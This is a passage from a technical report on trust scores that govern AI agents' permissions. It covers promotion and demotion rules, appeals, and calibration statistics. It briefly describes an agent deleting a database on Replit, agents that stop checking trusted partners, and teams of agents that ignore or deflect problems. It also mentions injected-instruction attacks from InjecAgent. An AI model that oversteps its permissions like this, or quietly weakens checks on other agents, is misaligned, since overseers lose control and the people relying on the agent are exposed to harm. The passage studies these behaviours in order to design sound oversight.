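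| Interval | Readiness | Level that matches readiness | Level under TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1 | 3 |

No single step exceeds 0.10, so TRAP never lowers the level. The agent would keep level 3 even if its readiness kept falling to zero. Setting the trigger at 0.05 would catch this decline but miss a decline made up of ten 0.03 steps.

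The formula also prevents agents from being promoted to level 5. Promotion requires a readiness of 0.85, but readiness can't exceed 0.80, even with perfect trust and stability and no risk. An agent could hold level 5 only by starting there with perfect readings.

#### Sudden and gradual decline in simulation

Shihab and colleagues tested TRAP on 100 simulated histories of 100 intervals each. In every history, the agent's condition worsens at interval 40 and begins to recover at interval 60. They compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which needs three readings in a row to move the level in either direction, and with a fixed level. The table shows the average number of the 20 bad intervals in which the agent held more authority than its readiness justified.

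| Length of the decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interval | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

TRAP does far better than the symmetric rule when the decline is sudden, but about as badly as never changing the level when it is gradual. The figures fall for the longest decline only because readiness takes longer to drop below the level the agent holds. After a sudden decline, TRAP also made its first promotion 10.7 intervals into the recovery, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. But 55% of TRAP's promotions during recovery came while the agent's trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48% for the symmetric rule.

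This experiment used no real agents. The signals are random numbers, the levels carry no permissions, and "too much authority" means only more authority than TRAP's own bands would give. But the failure under gradual decline follows directly from the rule, so it doesn't depend on the simulation.

Scores may also usually decline gradually, because many scoring formulas smooth them. Trust counts for half of readiness, so if the other two signals stay the same, trust has to fall by more than 0.20 in one interval to trigger the first step. AgentCap is the only one of the four systems (GaaS, RewardService, DynaTrust and AgentCap) that lowers the refund agent's score that much for one attempted leak after 100 clean actions. An operator who feeds a smoothed score into TRAP could easily create a rule that promotes agents and never demotes them.

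#### Same condition, different levels

Two agents with identical readings can hold different levels under TRAP, because an agent can keep a level it reached earlier. For example, three agents could all settle at a readiness of 0.53. One that declined gradually from 0.70 would still be at level 4, and one that declined gradually from 0.60 would still be at level 3. One that dropped sharply to level 1 and then recovered would rise to level 2 after three good readings and stay there, because level 3 requires 0.55. These differences would last as long as readiness stayed at 0.53.

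Shihab and colleagues report that in earlier work they built pairs of histories ending in the same readings and found a three-level gap in all 50 conditions they tested. Some of that gap would close with time, because an agent at level 0 with a readiness above 0.50 would soon earn promotions.

Some dependence on history is reasonable because it stops agents from repeatedly switching between levels, and an operator may well want a recently compromised agent to wait. But the trust score already includes the agent's history, so TRAP counts it twice. A relying party that sees only the level also can't tell whether it reflects the agent's present condition or an old one.

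As a remedy, Shihab and colleagues suggest keeping the quick demotion and adding a second trigger based on how low readiness is, but they haven't tested this. For example, TRAP could also lower an agent to the matching level after three readings in a row below its current band. In the five-step decline, the agent would then fall to level 2 at interval 4, and to level 1 two intervals after reaching 0.30 if it stayed there. They also suggest letting the inherited level fade when conditions are stable, which would narrow the gaps between identical agents.

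### Promotion by people

The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework leaves promotion to people. It has four levels, named after job titles.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Minimum time before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read, analyse and report | Oversee it continuously | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions | Approve every action | 4 weeks |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people | Read the notifications | 8 weeks |
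| Principal | Act alone within its domain | Set the strategy and handle edge cases | – |

An agent has to pass five gates to move up a level. The performance gate requires more than 95% accuracy for Senior and more than 99% for Principal. The security gate adds penetration testing for Senior and adversarial testing for Principal. The business gate requires measurable benefits, and the incident gate requires no critical incidents at the agent's current level. The final gate is approval by the technical and business owners, plus the security team for promotions to Senior or above and a risk committee for promotions to Principal.

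Refunds are a Senior task, so the shop's agent would spend at least six weeks reading cases and recommending refunds before paying one on its own. This is much slower than under Microsoft's conservative thresholds, and it requires someone to look beyond the score. Reviewers can ask why the agent made its mistakes, whether the test period included difficult cases, and whether the model has changed since.

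The human gates have weaknesses too. The framework measures a Junior agent by how often people accept its recommendations, but it also lists approval fatigue as a risk at that level. A tired manager who accepts everything would give the agent an excellent acceptance rate. The only evidence offered is the experience of an unnamed healthcare IT team, whose agent reached Junior and had more than 95% of its recommendations approved without changes. Even if the team reviewed them carefully, it changed or rejected up to one recommendation in twenty, and at the next level nobody would stop those before they took effect.

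Utah is running a similar public experiment. In October 2026, the state let an AI system from Nolla Health write initial acne prescriptions with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the system sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After 500 patients, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

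These stages depend on the number of patients, which measures experience rather than quality. Nolla must also report how often its system agrees with the physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, but neither outlet mentions a minimum rate. For a related pilot on prescription renewals, run by a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which a physician reviews afterwards. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Two other companies in Utah's programme need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

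Some of Nolla's limits don't loosen with experience. The system can prescribe only eight creams and gels. It may not treat severe acne or prescribe oral drugs, and conditions such as pregnancy exclude a patient. A good record can change how closely the system is reviewed, but not what the state allows it to do. The shop could likewise let its agent earn lighter review of small refunds while never giving it access to the customer list.

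### When agents stop checking each other

AI agents also relax their own checks on partners with a good record, without any operator changing a threshold. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this with a game in which four agents each know the answer to one puzzle and need all four answers to escape. An agent can pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle. An agent that submits a wrong set of answers dies, but if nobody submits anything in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a script whose reliability Chen controlled.

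Chen compared each model with a copy of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory of a reliable partner | With memory, after the partner failed in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
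| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four most capable models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85% when the partner was always right. The last column covers the ten games after a single early failure, when the partner made no more mistakes. In those games, the two Claude models and GPT-5.1 still checked less than half as often as their copies without memory.

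The timing of failures also mattered. After a partner failed twice in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that partner. When the two failures were four games apart, the share was 24%, the same as for a partner that had never failed. Like TRAP, Sonnet reacted to concentrated problems but largely missed scattered ones.

Chen argues against making agents check everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost everything and had the worst score in every scenario. In the scenarios where the partner failed, 99% of its agents' deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted. But agents in the game die if they delay, whereas a shop that holds a refund for a manager's approval loses only a day. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic, and Chen ran the reliable-partner condition only five times per model, so the percentages may not carry over to office work.

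If they do carry over even roughly, the shop has a problem with its document checker. After a few hundred correct receipts, the refund agent may stop checking the document checker's answers closely. The governance service relies on the same clean record, so it may relax its own controls at about the same time, weakening two safeguards that seem independent.

A fixed share of random checks at every score would prevent this. Nolla's monthly 10% check is such a minimum, though a fairly low one. If the system wrote five bad prescriptions in a month, the physician would have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one. With twenty, the chance would be about 88%.

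### Demotion and unfinished work

TRAP demotes an agent immediately after a sharp drop, and the Agentic Trust Framework automatically demotes a Principal after any significant incident. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), who work at Ericsson, take the opposite approach in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*. Their proposal scores the tools that agents from different suppliers share when they run a mobile phone network.

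A trusted tool whose score falls below 70 out of 100 becomes "monitored" but keeps all its permissions. After at least 24 hours as "monitored", a score below 50 makes it "restricted", which leaves it read-only. After at least four more hours, a score below 20 makes it "revoked". A tool can't skip a stage, so full revocation takes at least 28 hours, even if a single event drops the score from 80 to below 20. At two calls a minute, the rate in the paper's simulation, the tool could receive 2,880 calls before it lost write access.

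The delay protects against false alarms, such as a brief dip in performance during planned maintenance, and gives operators time to step in. News of the first demotion also reaches other suppliers' agents almost immediately, so they can stop using the tool. The operator can override the waiting times by changing the policy. Still, a critical violation can cost a newly added tool all its permissions at once, but not an established one, so the network is most exposed to the tools with the widest access. Sharma and colleagues simulated how quickly news of a demotion reaches other suppliers, but their simulation doesn't show whether 28 hours is a sensible wait.

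How quickly to demote an agent depends on how much harm a mistaken demotion would do. If the shop's agent loses its payment rights by mistake, some customers wait a day for their refunds, so immediate demotion is the better choice. Removing a tool that keeps a phone network running could do more damage than leaving it in place, but making it read-only immediately would often be a reasonable compromise.

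The service may also demote an agent in the middle of a task. Suppose the refund agent has paid a customer but hasn't yet marked the order as refunded when its score falls below the threshold. If the service just blocks the next call, the order still looks unpaid, and whoever picks up the case may pay the customer again. Sharma and colleagues suspend a tool's active sessions when the tool becomes restricted and end them when its trust is revoked. The shop could similarly stop the agent from starting new refunds and put half-finished ones in a manager's queue with a list of completed steps. If the shop suspects an attack, it should cut the agent off immediately and sort out the open cases by hand. AgentCap's permits help here because they last only 30 seconds, so an agent keeps little authority after the service withdraws its rights.

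Past work may need checking too, because the problem may have begun before the score fell. Sharma and colleagues propose searching the log for every change the tool made in the previous 72 hours and tracing which services depend on those changes. In their worked example, the search finds 847 changes to 12 radio cells, which affect three parts of the network. The operator can then prioritize instead of undoing everything. For the shop, this would mean re-reading three days of refunds after the agent was caught breaking a rule. The search needs a complete log, and a slow decline could have started well before the 72-hour window.

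### Restoration and appeal

An agent that has lost its permissions needs a way to regain them, or operators will be reluctant to remove them. Microsoft's guide has two routes back after a serious failure, but they are inconsistent. If the service quarantines an agent for anomalous behaviour, a person has to reinstate it, and it restarts at 300. At 10 points a day, it takes 30 days to return to 600. But if repeated violations push an agent below 300, it goes through an investigation and re-registration, and then gets the normal starting score for its type, which is 600 with a verified sponsor. The agent with repeated violations therefore returns with twice the score of the quarantined one. An operator can fix this by starting both at 300.

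Sharma and colleagues tie restoration more closely to the cause of the failure. A monitored tool regains full trust automatically after 14 days without anomalies and a score of at least 80, 10 points above the score at which it lost that status. A restricted tool also needs an operator's approval to move up. A revoked tool needs approval and evidence that someone has dealt with the root cause, and it returns only as restricted. Each further revocation doubles the minimum observation period, from 7 days to 14, 28 and finally 56, so a tool with an unsolved fault can't keep cycling in and out of service.

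Requiring someone to find the cause makes sense for agents as well. If a developer finds that a bad instruction caused the refund agent's violations and fixes the instruction, a long run of clean actions adds little to what a test of the corrected agent would show. If nobody finds the cause, clean actions may only mean that the situation that triggered the violations hasn't come up again.

Under GaaS, agents and users can appeal to a human reviewer when they believe the service misapplied a rule, and the reviewer can consult the log. In high-risk areas, GaaS can require several people to approve a blocked action before it goes ahead. Gaurav and colleagues don't set a deadline for the review or explain what happens to the score when an appeal succeeds.

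A customer and an operator would appeal for different reasons. The customer wants the refund, and the quickest remedy is review by a person who can decide the case. In the Legion pilot, a patient who asks for human review always gets it. The operator, here a shop, wants the wrongful violation removed from its agent's record, which a refund wouldn't do.

To correct a wrongly recorded anomaly, the service has to delete the false entry and recompute the score from that point. Suppose AgentCap wrongly records an anomaly after the refund agent's first 100 clean actions, which cuts its score from 0.927 to 0.649. The shop wins its appeal 50 clean actions later, when the score has recovered to 0.787. Recomputing the score gives 0.956, whereas adding back the lost 0.278 would give 1.066, above the maximum of 1. The service should also delete any later denials that the wrongly lowered score caused.

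## Testing whether the score predicts behaviour

Tying permissions to a score makes sense only if agents with higher scores go on to break fewer rules. To test this, an operator has to compare each agent's score with what the agent did after the score was computed. A score computed from March's actions, for example, has to be tested against April's, because it will naturally match the actions it was computed from.

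### What a calibrated score looks like

Suppose a governance provider scores the refund agents of many shops. On 1 April it saves every agent's score, and at the end of the month it counts the violations in each group of agents with similar scores. The figures below are invented.

| Score on 1 April | Actions in April | Violations the score implies | Violations found | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
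| 0.99 | 4,000 | 40 | 44 | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 100 | 96 | 4.8% |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 100 | 240 | 24% |
| 0.80 | 500 | 100 | 230 | 46% |

The scores in the top two rows are well calibrated. Those in the bottom two are far too high, since agents with a score of 0.90 complied only 76% of the time. The ranking is still correct, so the provider could keep its formula and publish the actual compliance rate beside each score.

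A score can also be calibrated but useless for choosing between agents. If every agent in a fleet breaks one rule in fifty, a score of 0.98 for each is accurate, but it doesn't help the shop decide which agent should handle large refunds. A test therefore needs to cover both calibration and ranking. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that an agent that later misbehaved had a worse score than one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

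The Brier score also accounts for calibration. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for compliance and 0 for a violation, so lower is better. For an agent that complies in 98% of its actions, a forecast of 0.98 gives a Brier score of 0.020 and a forecast of 0.80 gives 0.052.

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tested a deployed agent's trust score against its later behaviour. The nearest match is *NeuroState-Bench* (2026), which examines a composite score for how well agents keep to their commitments, but on a benchmark rather than in deployment. The composite had an AUC of 0.848. Plain accuracy on the benchmark's probe questions, a much simpler measure, did about as well overall. It had an AUC of 0.859 and was better calibrated, but the composite did better on a measure that rewards ranking the true cases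 at the top.

### Reading the GaaS score as a probability

Gaurav and colleagues claim that the score is a cautious estimate of the probability of compliance, and their trading simulation allows a rough check of this. Agents running on three open models proposed trades using historical market data, first without GaaS, then with it, and finally with it while the researchers planted rule-breaking trades.

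| Trading run | Mean trust score | Actions recorded | Allowed without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0.727 | – | – |
| GaaS | 0.673 | 42 | 9 (21%) |
| GaaS with planted violations | 0.639 | 710 | 7 (1%) |

In the third run, GaaS blocked 693 actions, issued five warnings and sent five cases to a human. A cautious estimate of compliance would have been about 0.21 or lower in the second run and about 0.01 in the third. The scores were roughly three times and sixty times those estimates. The scores fall as conduct gets worse, but the drop from 0.673 to 0.639 is less than half the standard deviation of the scores in the ungoverned run (0.079).

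This is an easier test than forecasting, because the scores come from the same runs as the violations. Averaging might explain part of the gap in the third run, if a few hostile agents made most of the trades and the mean gave every agent equal weight. This explanation works less well for the second run, where all three models broke the same position-size rule.

The published formulas don't reproduce the reported numbers either. The appendix formula gives at most 0.29 when applied to the totals of the second run with the recommended trading weights. For the ungoverned run, which had no recorded violations, it would give 1, and the main-text formula would give 1.5. The reported mean was 0.727.

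The mean scores in the essay test can't be probabilities because they are above 1, and some also exceed the main-text formula's limit of 1.7. With GaaS running, the means were 1.63 for DeepSeek-R1, 2.08 for Llama-3 and 2.28 for Qwen-3, but only one essay passed the audit, a pass rate of 6.7%. Capping the scores at 1 wouldn't help, because all three models would have a perfect score, even in the run where the researchers prompted them for hate speech and fake compliance.

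Gaurav and colleagues tested how the choice of weights affects the score. They varied each weight between 0.1 and 1 while holding the others at 0.5, simulated agents that took 100 actions each, and chose values that balanced responsiveness to important violations with a stable score. They report that small changes to the weights don't reverse the ranking of agents. However, scores can rank agents consistently and still correspond to the wrong probabilities, and none of the tests compared a score with what the agent did next.

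### Scales and weights set by judgement

In Microsoft's calibration guide, a score of 450 out of 1,000 puts an agent on probation, with read-only access. In its monitoring tutorial, the same score falls in the "standard" tier, where new agents normally start. The guide's score combines compliance, task success, anomalies and identity, while the tutorial's combines the five parts of RewardService, so the same agent would probably get a different total under each. The pages may describe different versions of the software.

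The bands also conflict with other settings on the same pages. The tutorial's "probationary" tier runs from 200 to 399, but its default settings revoke any agent below 300, so an agent at 250 is both under observation and revoked. The guide's sample report shows a total of 750, but applying the guide's weights to the listed parts gives 772.5.

Neither scale has observed violation rates for its bands, so an operator can use the scores only to rank agents until it has collected its own data on later violations.

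Quadri acknowledges the same gap in KYA. KYA's weights come from governance literature, expert judgement and simulated attacks, and nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. Quadri calls this calibration the most consequential future work.

The paper replays one incident, in which an autonomous agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database in July 2025. Quadri rebuilt the agent's definition from the public account and got a KYA risk score of 91 out of 100, in the "critical" band. That score would have sent the deletion to a human for approval. Quadri calls this "One data point, not a calibration study". To interpret a score of 91, one would also need to know how many other agents with that score never deleted anything.

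TRAP's developers describe the weights and cutoffs in their six-level authority rule as design values that they have neither calibrated nor optimised. Shihab and colleagues also say that the trust level of 0.60, which they use to judge whether a promotion came too early, has not been validated in operation. Across four sets of weights, the average wait before the first promotion in recovery ranged from 10.0 to 12.6 intervals, and no outcome data show which set is best. Kaptein and colleagues list risk calibration as an open problem for their path policies.

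Expert judgement may be a weak substitute for outcome data. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, had roughly 29 practitioners score the risks of applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) found that their ranking agreed only weakly with a large collection of incidents.

The incident data had problems too. It was much better for detecting some risks than others, and it couldn't be used to rank three of them at all. The final list gave the experts three quarters of the weight and the data one quarter. This seems a sensible compromise for a public ranking, but it suggests that a provider shouldn't expect to set its weights from public incident reports alone.

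Hood's draft standard deliberately does not specify a scoring formula. It follows credit bureaus, which share identifiers and a format for exchanging scores but keep their formulas private. Two issuers may reasonably weigh the same evidence differently, and Hood treats the formula as a provider's intellectual property and a way to compete. The draft gives fixed meanings only to 0, 0.50 and 1. Each organisation that uses the scores decides what the values in between mean.

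Leaving the formula open isn't necessarily a problem. A lender can test a secret credit formula by checking who repaid, and a payment company could test an agent score the same way, using only the scores and later outcomes. Hood's draft recommends that issuers describe their methods publicly, but it doesn't recommend that they publish later violation rates. Without those rates, a payment company can't put scores from different issuers on a common scale.

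### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent's true violation rate is *p* and its actions are independent. The chance that *n* actions in a row contain no violation is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

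The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean actions in a row | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations per 10,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Each violation raises the bound, to about 4.7/*n* for one violation in *n* actions and about 6.3/*n* for two. The refund agent began with four violations in 200 actions, a recorded rate of 2%, but its true rate could be as high as 4.5%.

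This method takes too long to test for rare disasters. To skip review of a possible $1 million leak, an agent must commit fewer than one violation in 200,000 actions. To show that an agent meets this standard, the shop would need about 600,000 clean actions in a row, which would take about 16 years at 100 actions a day.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if someone chose it from many after seeing the results. Suppose a shop tries fifty agents that each break a policy in 3% of their actions. Two or three will probably get through their first 100 actions without a violation. If the shop deploys only those, it has selected lucky agents, and their later violation rate will still be 3%.

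#### Why actions are seldom independent

The bound assumes that actions are independent, but an agent's actions usually come in groups that share a conversation, a customer or a set of instructions. If a faulty instruction makes the refund agent misread dates on foreign orders, the agent may get every domestic order right and every foreign one wrong. A thousand correct domestic refunds then provide very little evidence about the next foreign order. Attackers add to the problem because they will repeat a request that works.

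Earlier actions can also change later ones directly. In the queues from *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, the clean actions at the start partly cause the later violation.

The paper's statistics account for the grouping of related episodes. Where the comparison runs contained no violations, the smallest possible *p*-value in its exact test is 2/2<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* is the number of groups that contain a violation. If all the violations fall in five groups, the *p*-value is at least 0.06, above the usual 0.05 limit for significance, however many violations each group contains.

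An operator can make a rough correction by converting its actions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of actions in each conversation, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes of actions in the same conversation are, from 0 for no link to 1 for identical outcomes. If 3,000 clean actions come from 300 conversations of ten actions each and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 545 independent actions, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 300 independent actions, and the bound is 1%. The operator can't estimate ρ from a record without violations, so they have to estimate it from similar agents or, to be safe, count conversations instead of actions.

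### When the checker makes mistakes

The calculations so far treat every recorded violation as real. Suppose an agent breaks a policy in 1% of its actions, and the governance service catches 90% of these violations but wrongly flags 2% of clean actions. Over 10,000 actions, it records the following.

| | Actions | Recorded as violations |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 100 | 90 |
| Clean actions | 9,900 | 198 |
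| Total | 10,000 | 288 |

The recorded violation rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and only 31% of the recorded violations are real. If the score is the share of actions with no recorded violation, the agent gets 0.971 instead of the correct 0.990.

False alarms also make good and bad agents look more alike. A perfect agent would have a recorded violation rate of 2%, and one that breaks twice as many rules as the agent described earlier would have a rate of 3.76%. Doubling the real violations raises the recorded rate by less than a third.

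If the operator knows the checker's error rates, it can recover the true rate with a standard correction:

true rate = (recorded rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

where *f* is the false alarm rate and *c* is the share of real violations caught. For the agent above, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on *f*. If the checker's false alarm rate were really 2.5% and the operator still assumed 2%, the correction would give 1.6%.

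Published false alarm rates can be far above 2%. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compared seven ways of flagging risky actions on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes attacks on agents. False alarm rates ranged from 36.7%, for the paper's own method, to 90%. That method missed only 3.9% of risky cases, but if 1% of actions were real violations, it would flag 37% of all actions, and about one flag in 39 would be correct. The tests used GPT-4o, an old model, on tasks designed around attacks, so a checker for routine refunds may well do better. The operator would still have to measure the checker's error rates on its own traffic.

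Reported accuracy figures often come from test sets with an unrealistic share of violations. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports that its checker had 97.0% precision and 87.0% recall on 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. These figures imply that the checker wrongly flagged about 3% of safe records. If only 1% of records were unsafe, its precision would fall to about 23%.

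The missed cases also followed a pattern. This checker compares tool calls with fixed rules, and whether the records it missed were unsafe depended on the meaning of what happened. An agent whose faults are mostly of that kind would get a cleaner record than it deserves. The correction formula wouldn't fix this, because it assumes the checker catches the same share of violations for every agent.

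### Blocked actions have no outcome

When the service blocks a refund, nobody learns whether the refund would have done harm. The $899 laptop refund broke a rule, but the customer was entitled to the money. Similarly, lenders never find out which of the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

The missing outcomes can even make a good score look wrong. Suppose the score correctly identifies a risky agent, and the shop responds by cutting the agent's refund limit to $100 and having a manager review everything it does. The agent causes little harm the following month. Meanwhile, an agent with a high score works without these restrictions and makes a few costly mistakes. Someone who compared only the losses would conclude that low scores predict good conduct.

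One remedy is to compute the score for a while without letting it affect permissions. All agents then work under the same conditions, and the operator can see which ones misbehave. Another is to count attempted violations as well as completed ones, although an agent without access to a tool may stop trying to use it.

Microsoft's toolkit offers a third option, called Shadow Mode, in which the agent works as usual but the software intercepts its requests and returns simulated results. This safely shows what an agent would attempt, but not what would have happened next, because no customer receives money, complains or sends a second request. Shadow Mode also relies on the toolkit's own rules to decide whether a request breaks a policy.

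Microsoft's sample rollout moves an agent to the next stage after an hour in this mode if its error rate is at most 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is that low would take 299 independent actions without an error, and many agents take fewer actions than that in an hour.

The shop can also have a reviewer check a random sample of blocked refunds by contacting the customer, looking at the order and deciding whether the payment would have been correct. For very small amounts, the shop could let a random few through and see whether they lead to losses. It shouldn't do this with actions such as exporting the customer list, where the harm from one bad outcome would far outweigh the value of the information.

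### Validating a score with its own verdicts

An agent that often writes "whatever" will keep violating the GaaS rule against hate speech, so its score will be low. That score predicts the service's future verdicts very well, but it doesn't measure whether the agent produces hate speech. No amount of extra data from the same checker would expose the mistake.

Hood calls a score of this kind "reflexive" because it mainly shows whether the issuer trusts the agent, not whether the agent behaves well. The draft recommends giving more weight to observable evidence than to compliance with the issuer's own policies. In practice the two overlap, because its examples of observable evidence include how often an agent exceeds its permitted scope, which someone has to define.

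The evaluation of TRAP measures excess authority against the same readiness score that the rule uses, so it can't show whether following the score prevents harm. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Circularity gets worse when the score influences the verdicts. AgentCap, for example, counts a denial caused by a low score as a new anomaly. In KYA, the component that blocks actions sends its findings to the component that scores misbehaviour, but doesn't use the score to decide whether to block the next action. Quadri chose this design so that past misbehaviour wouldn't block legitimate actions later. This removes the feedback loop, but the score still depends on the blocking component's verdicts and needs outside evidence to validate it.

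Good outside evidence comes from people or events that the governance service doesn't control. For refunds, this could be a bank reversing a payment, a stock count that finds a returned item missing, or an auditor who reads the case without seeing the score or the service's verdict. The Legion pilot in Utah similarly compares the system's decisions with physicians' decisions.

Public incident reports are less suitable. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects disclosed failures of AI agents but doesn't record how many agents were running or how many actions they took. It warns that its counts therefore can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen or how well a control works. The counts also depend on who publishes and what they report. One research site supplied the largest block of entries, companies with good disclosure programmes appear more often, and few people report a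 control that worked. A provider could use such a collection to find failures that its rules don't cover, but not to calculate a violation rate.

### Records from another setting

A score can be well calibrated for one kind of work and badly wrong for another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents completed, without human help, 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching runs, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

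An agent that spent 80% of its time on monitoring and 20% on serving code would have an overall success rate of 68%. If the mix were reversed, the rate would be 36%, although the agent's skill at each task hadn't changed. These figures measure success, not compliance, but an overall violation rate would depend on the task mix in the same way.

A change in the mix of tasks can also look like improvement. OpenAI's estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The company cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The refund agent's score could likewise rise if the shop started sending it simpler cases.

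*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that an agent with a high overall reputation may still not be trustworthy enough for a particular high-stakes task. It proposes replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a specific skill or field. The refund agent might have one record for refunds under $50 and another for disputed high-value claims. Separate records are more informative, but each contains fewer actions, so its upper bound is higher. An agent with 3,000 clean actions spread evenly over ten types of task has only 300 of each, which gives an upper bound of 1% per type.

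Working with other agents can also change an agent's behaviour. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied cooperative teams of agents that had each received alignment training. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. The researchers traced much of the teams' less safe behaviour to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave problems to each other.

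A record that the refund agent earned alone may therefore overstate how careful it will be when it works with a document checker and a fraud detector. Team structure also matters, since naming one agent as safety lead helped, but group chats and mutual critique didn't reliably help. If the shop changes the agents' responsibilities, it should test the whole team again, even if the agents stay the same.

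Test results have a similar limit. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 attacks in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions. *The Agent Incident Registry* sorted these attacks by the kind of deployment they resemble and found that they covered three of its twelve categories, namely office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. If an agent resisted all 1,054, the statistical upper bound on its failure rate for attacks of that kind would be about 0.3%, but there would be almost no evidence about the other nine categories.

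### A validation procedure

The shop should first choose an outcome and a time span that fit the decision it wants to make. If the score determines whether the agent may pay refunds without review for the next month, the outcome could be the share of that month's refunds an independent auditor judges wrongful. The shop should write this definition down before looking at the results. It also needs to wait for disputes and payment reversals to come in, or recent refunds will look better than they are.

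Next, it should set aside some data for testing and not use it to design the score. If the shop chose its weights using records from January to March, it can test them on April's. It should not split individual actions at random, because actions from the same conversation would end up in both the design data and the test data, making the score look more accurate than it is. A provider with many customers can also keep some customers out of the design data entirely, to test whether the score works for a new shop.

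The score should then be compared with three simpler baselines: the average violation rate of all agents, the agent's own rate over its last 100 actions, and the name of the model it uses. The five models that Nag and colleagues tested had such different averages that a complicated score might do little more than identify an agent's model.

The lower-scoring models also failed for different reasons. Sarvam 105B most often followed unsafe instructions, Llama 3.3 70B more often left tasks unfinished, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mainly misused its tools. A compliance score should therefore be compared with a baseline built from compliance data alone. If the score doesn't have a better AUC and Brier score than the baselines on the held-out data, the shop may as well use the simplest baseline.

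Once the score has passed, the shop can set thresholds from the observed rates. Suppose the auditor reads 500 randomly chosen refunds from each of three score bands and finds the numbers below, which are again invented. If each review costs $5, the break-even refund is $5 divided by the violation rate. The table uses the 95% upper bound for that rate, assuming the refunds are independent, so that a lucky sample doesn't make the limit too high.

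| Score band | Wrongful refunds in 500 | Upper bound | Largest refund to pay without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and above | 2 | 1.3% | About $400 |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 10 | 3.4% | About $150 |
| Below 0.97 | 30 | 8.1% | About $60 |

These limits are based on evidence, unlike an arbitrarily chosen threshold of 0.97, but they apply only to amounts that the sample covered. If nearly all the audited refunds were under $100, the shop would need to audit more large refunds before it had good reason to let the agent pay $400 without review.

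The shop has to repeat the test after any significant change to the agent and after any rule revision, which can change an agent's score even if its conduct stays the same. Customers and attackers also change over time, and the shop can catch this with a small random audit every month. It should return to the stricter limits if the violation rate in any band rises above the bound used to set that band's limits.

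## Protecting the score against manipulation

A validated score can stop predicting conduct once someone has a reason to raise it. A higher refund limit and acceptance by a payment company are both worth money, and there may be easier ways to get them than behaving better. Online marketplaces have faced this problem for decades. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) found that none of the systems it examined could resist every known attack.

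### Small tasks before a large one

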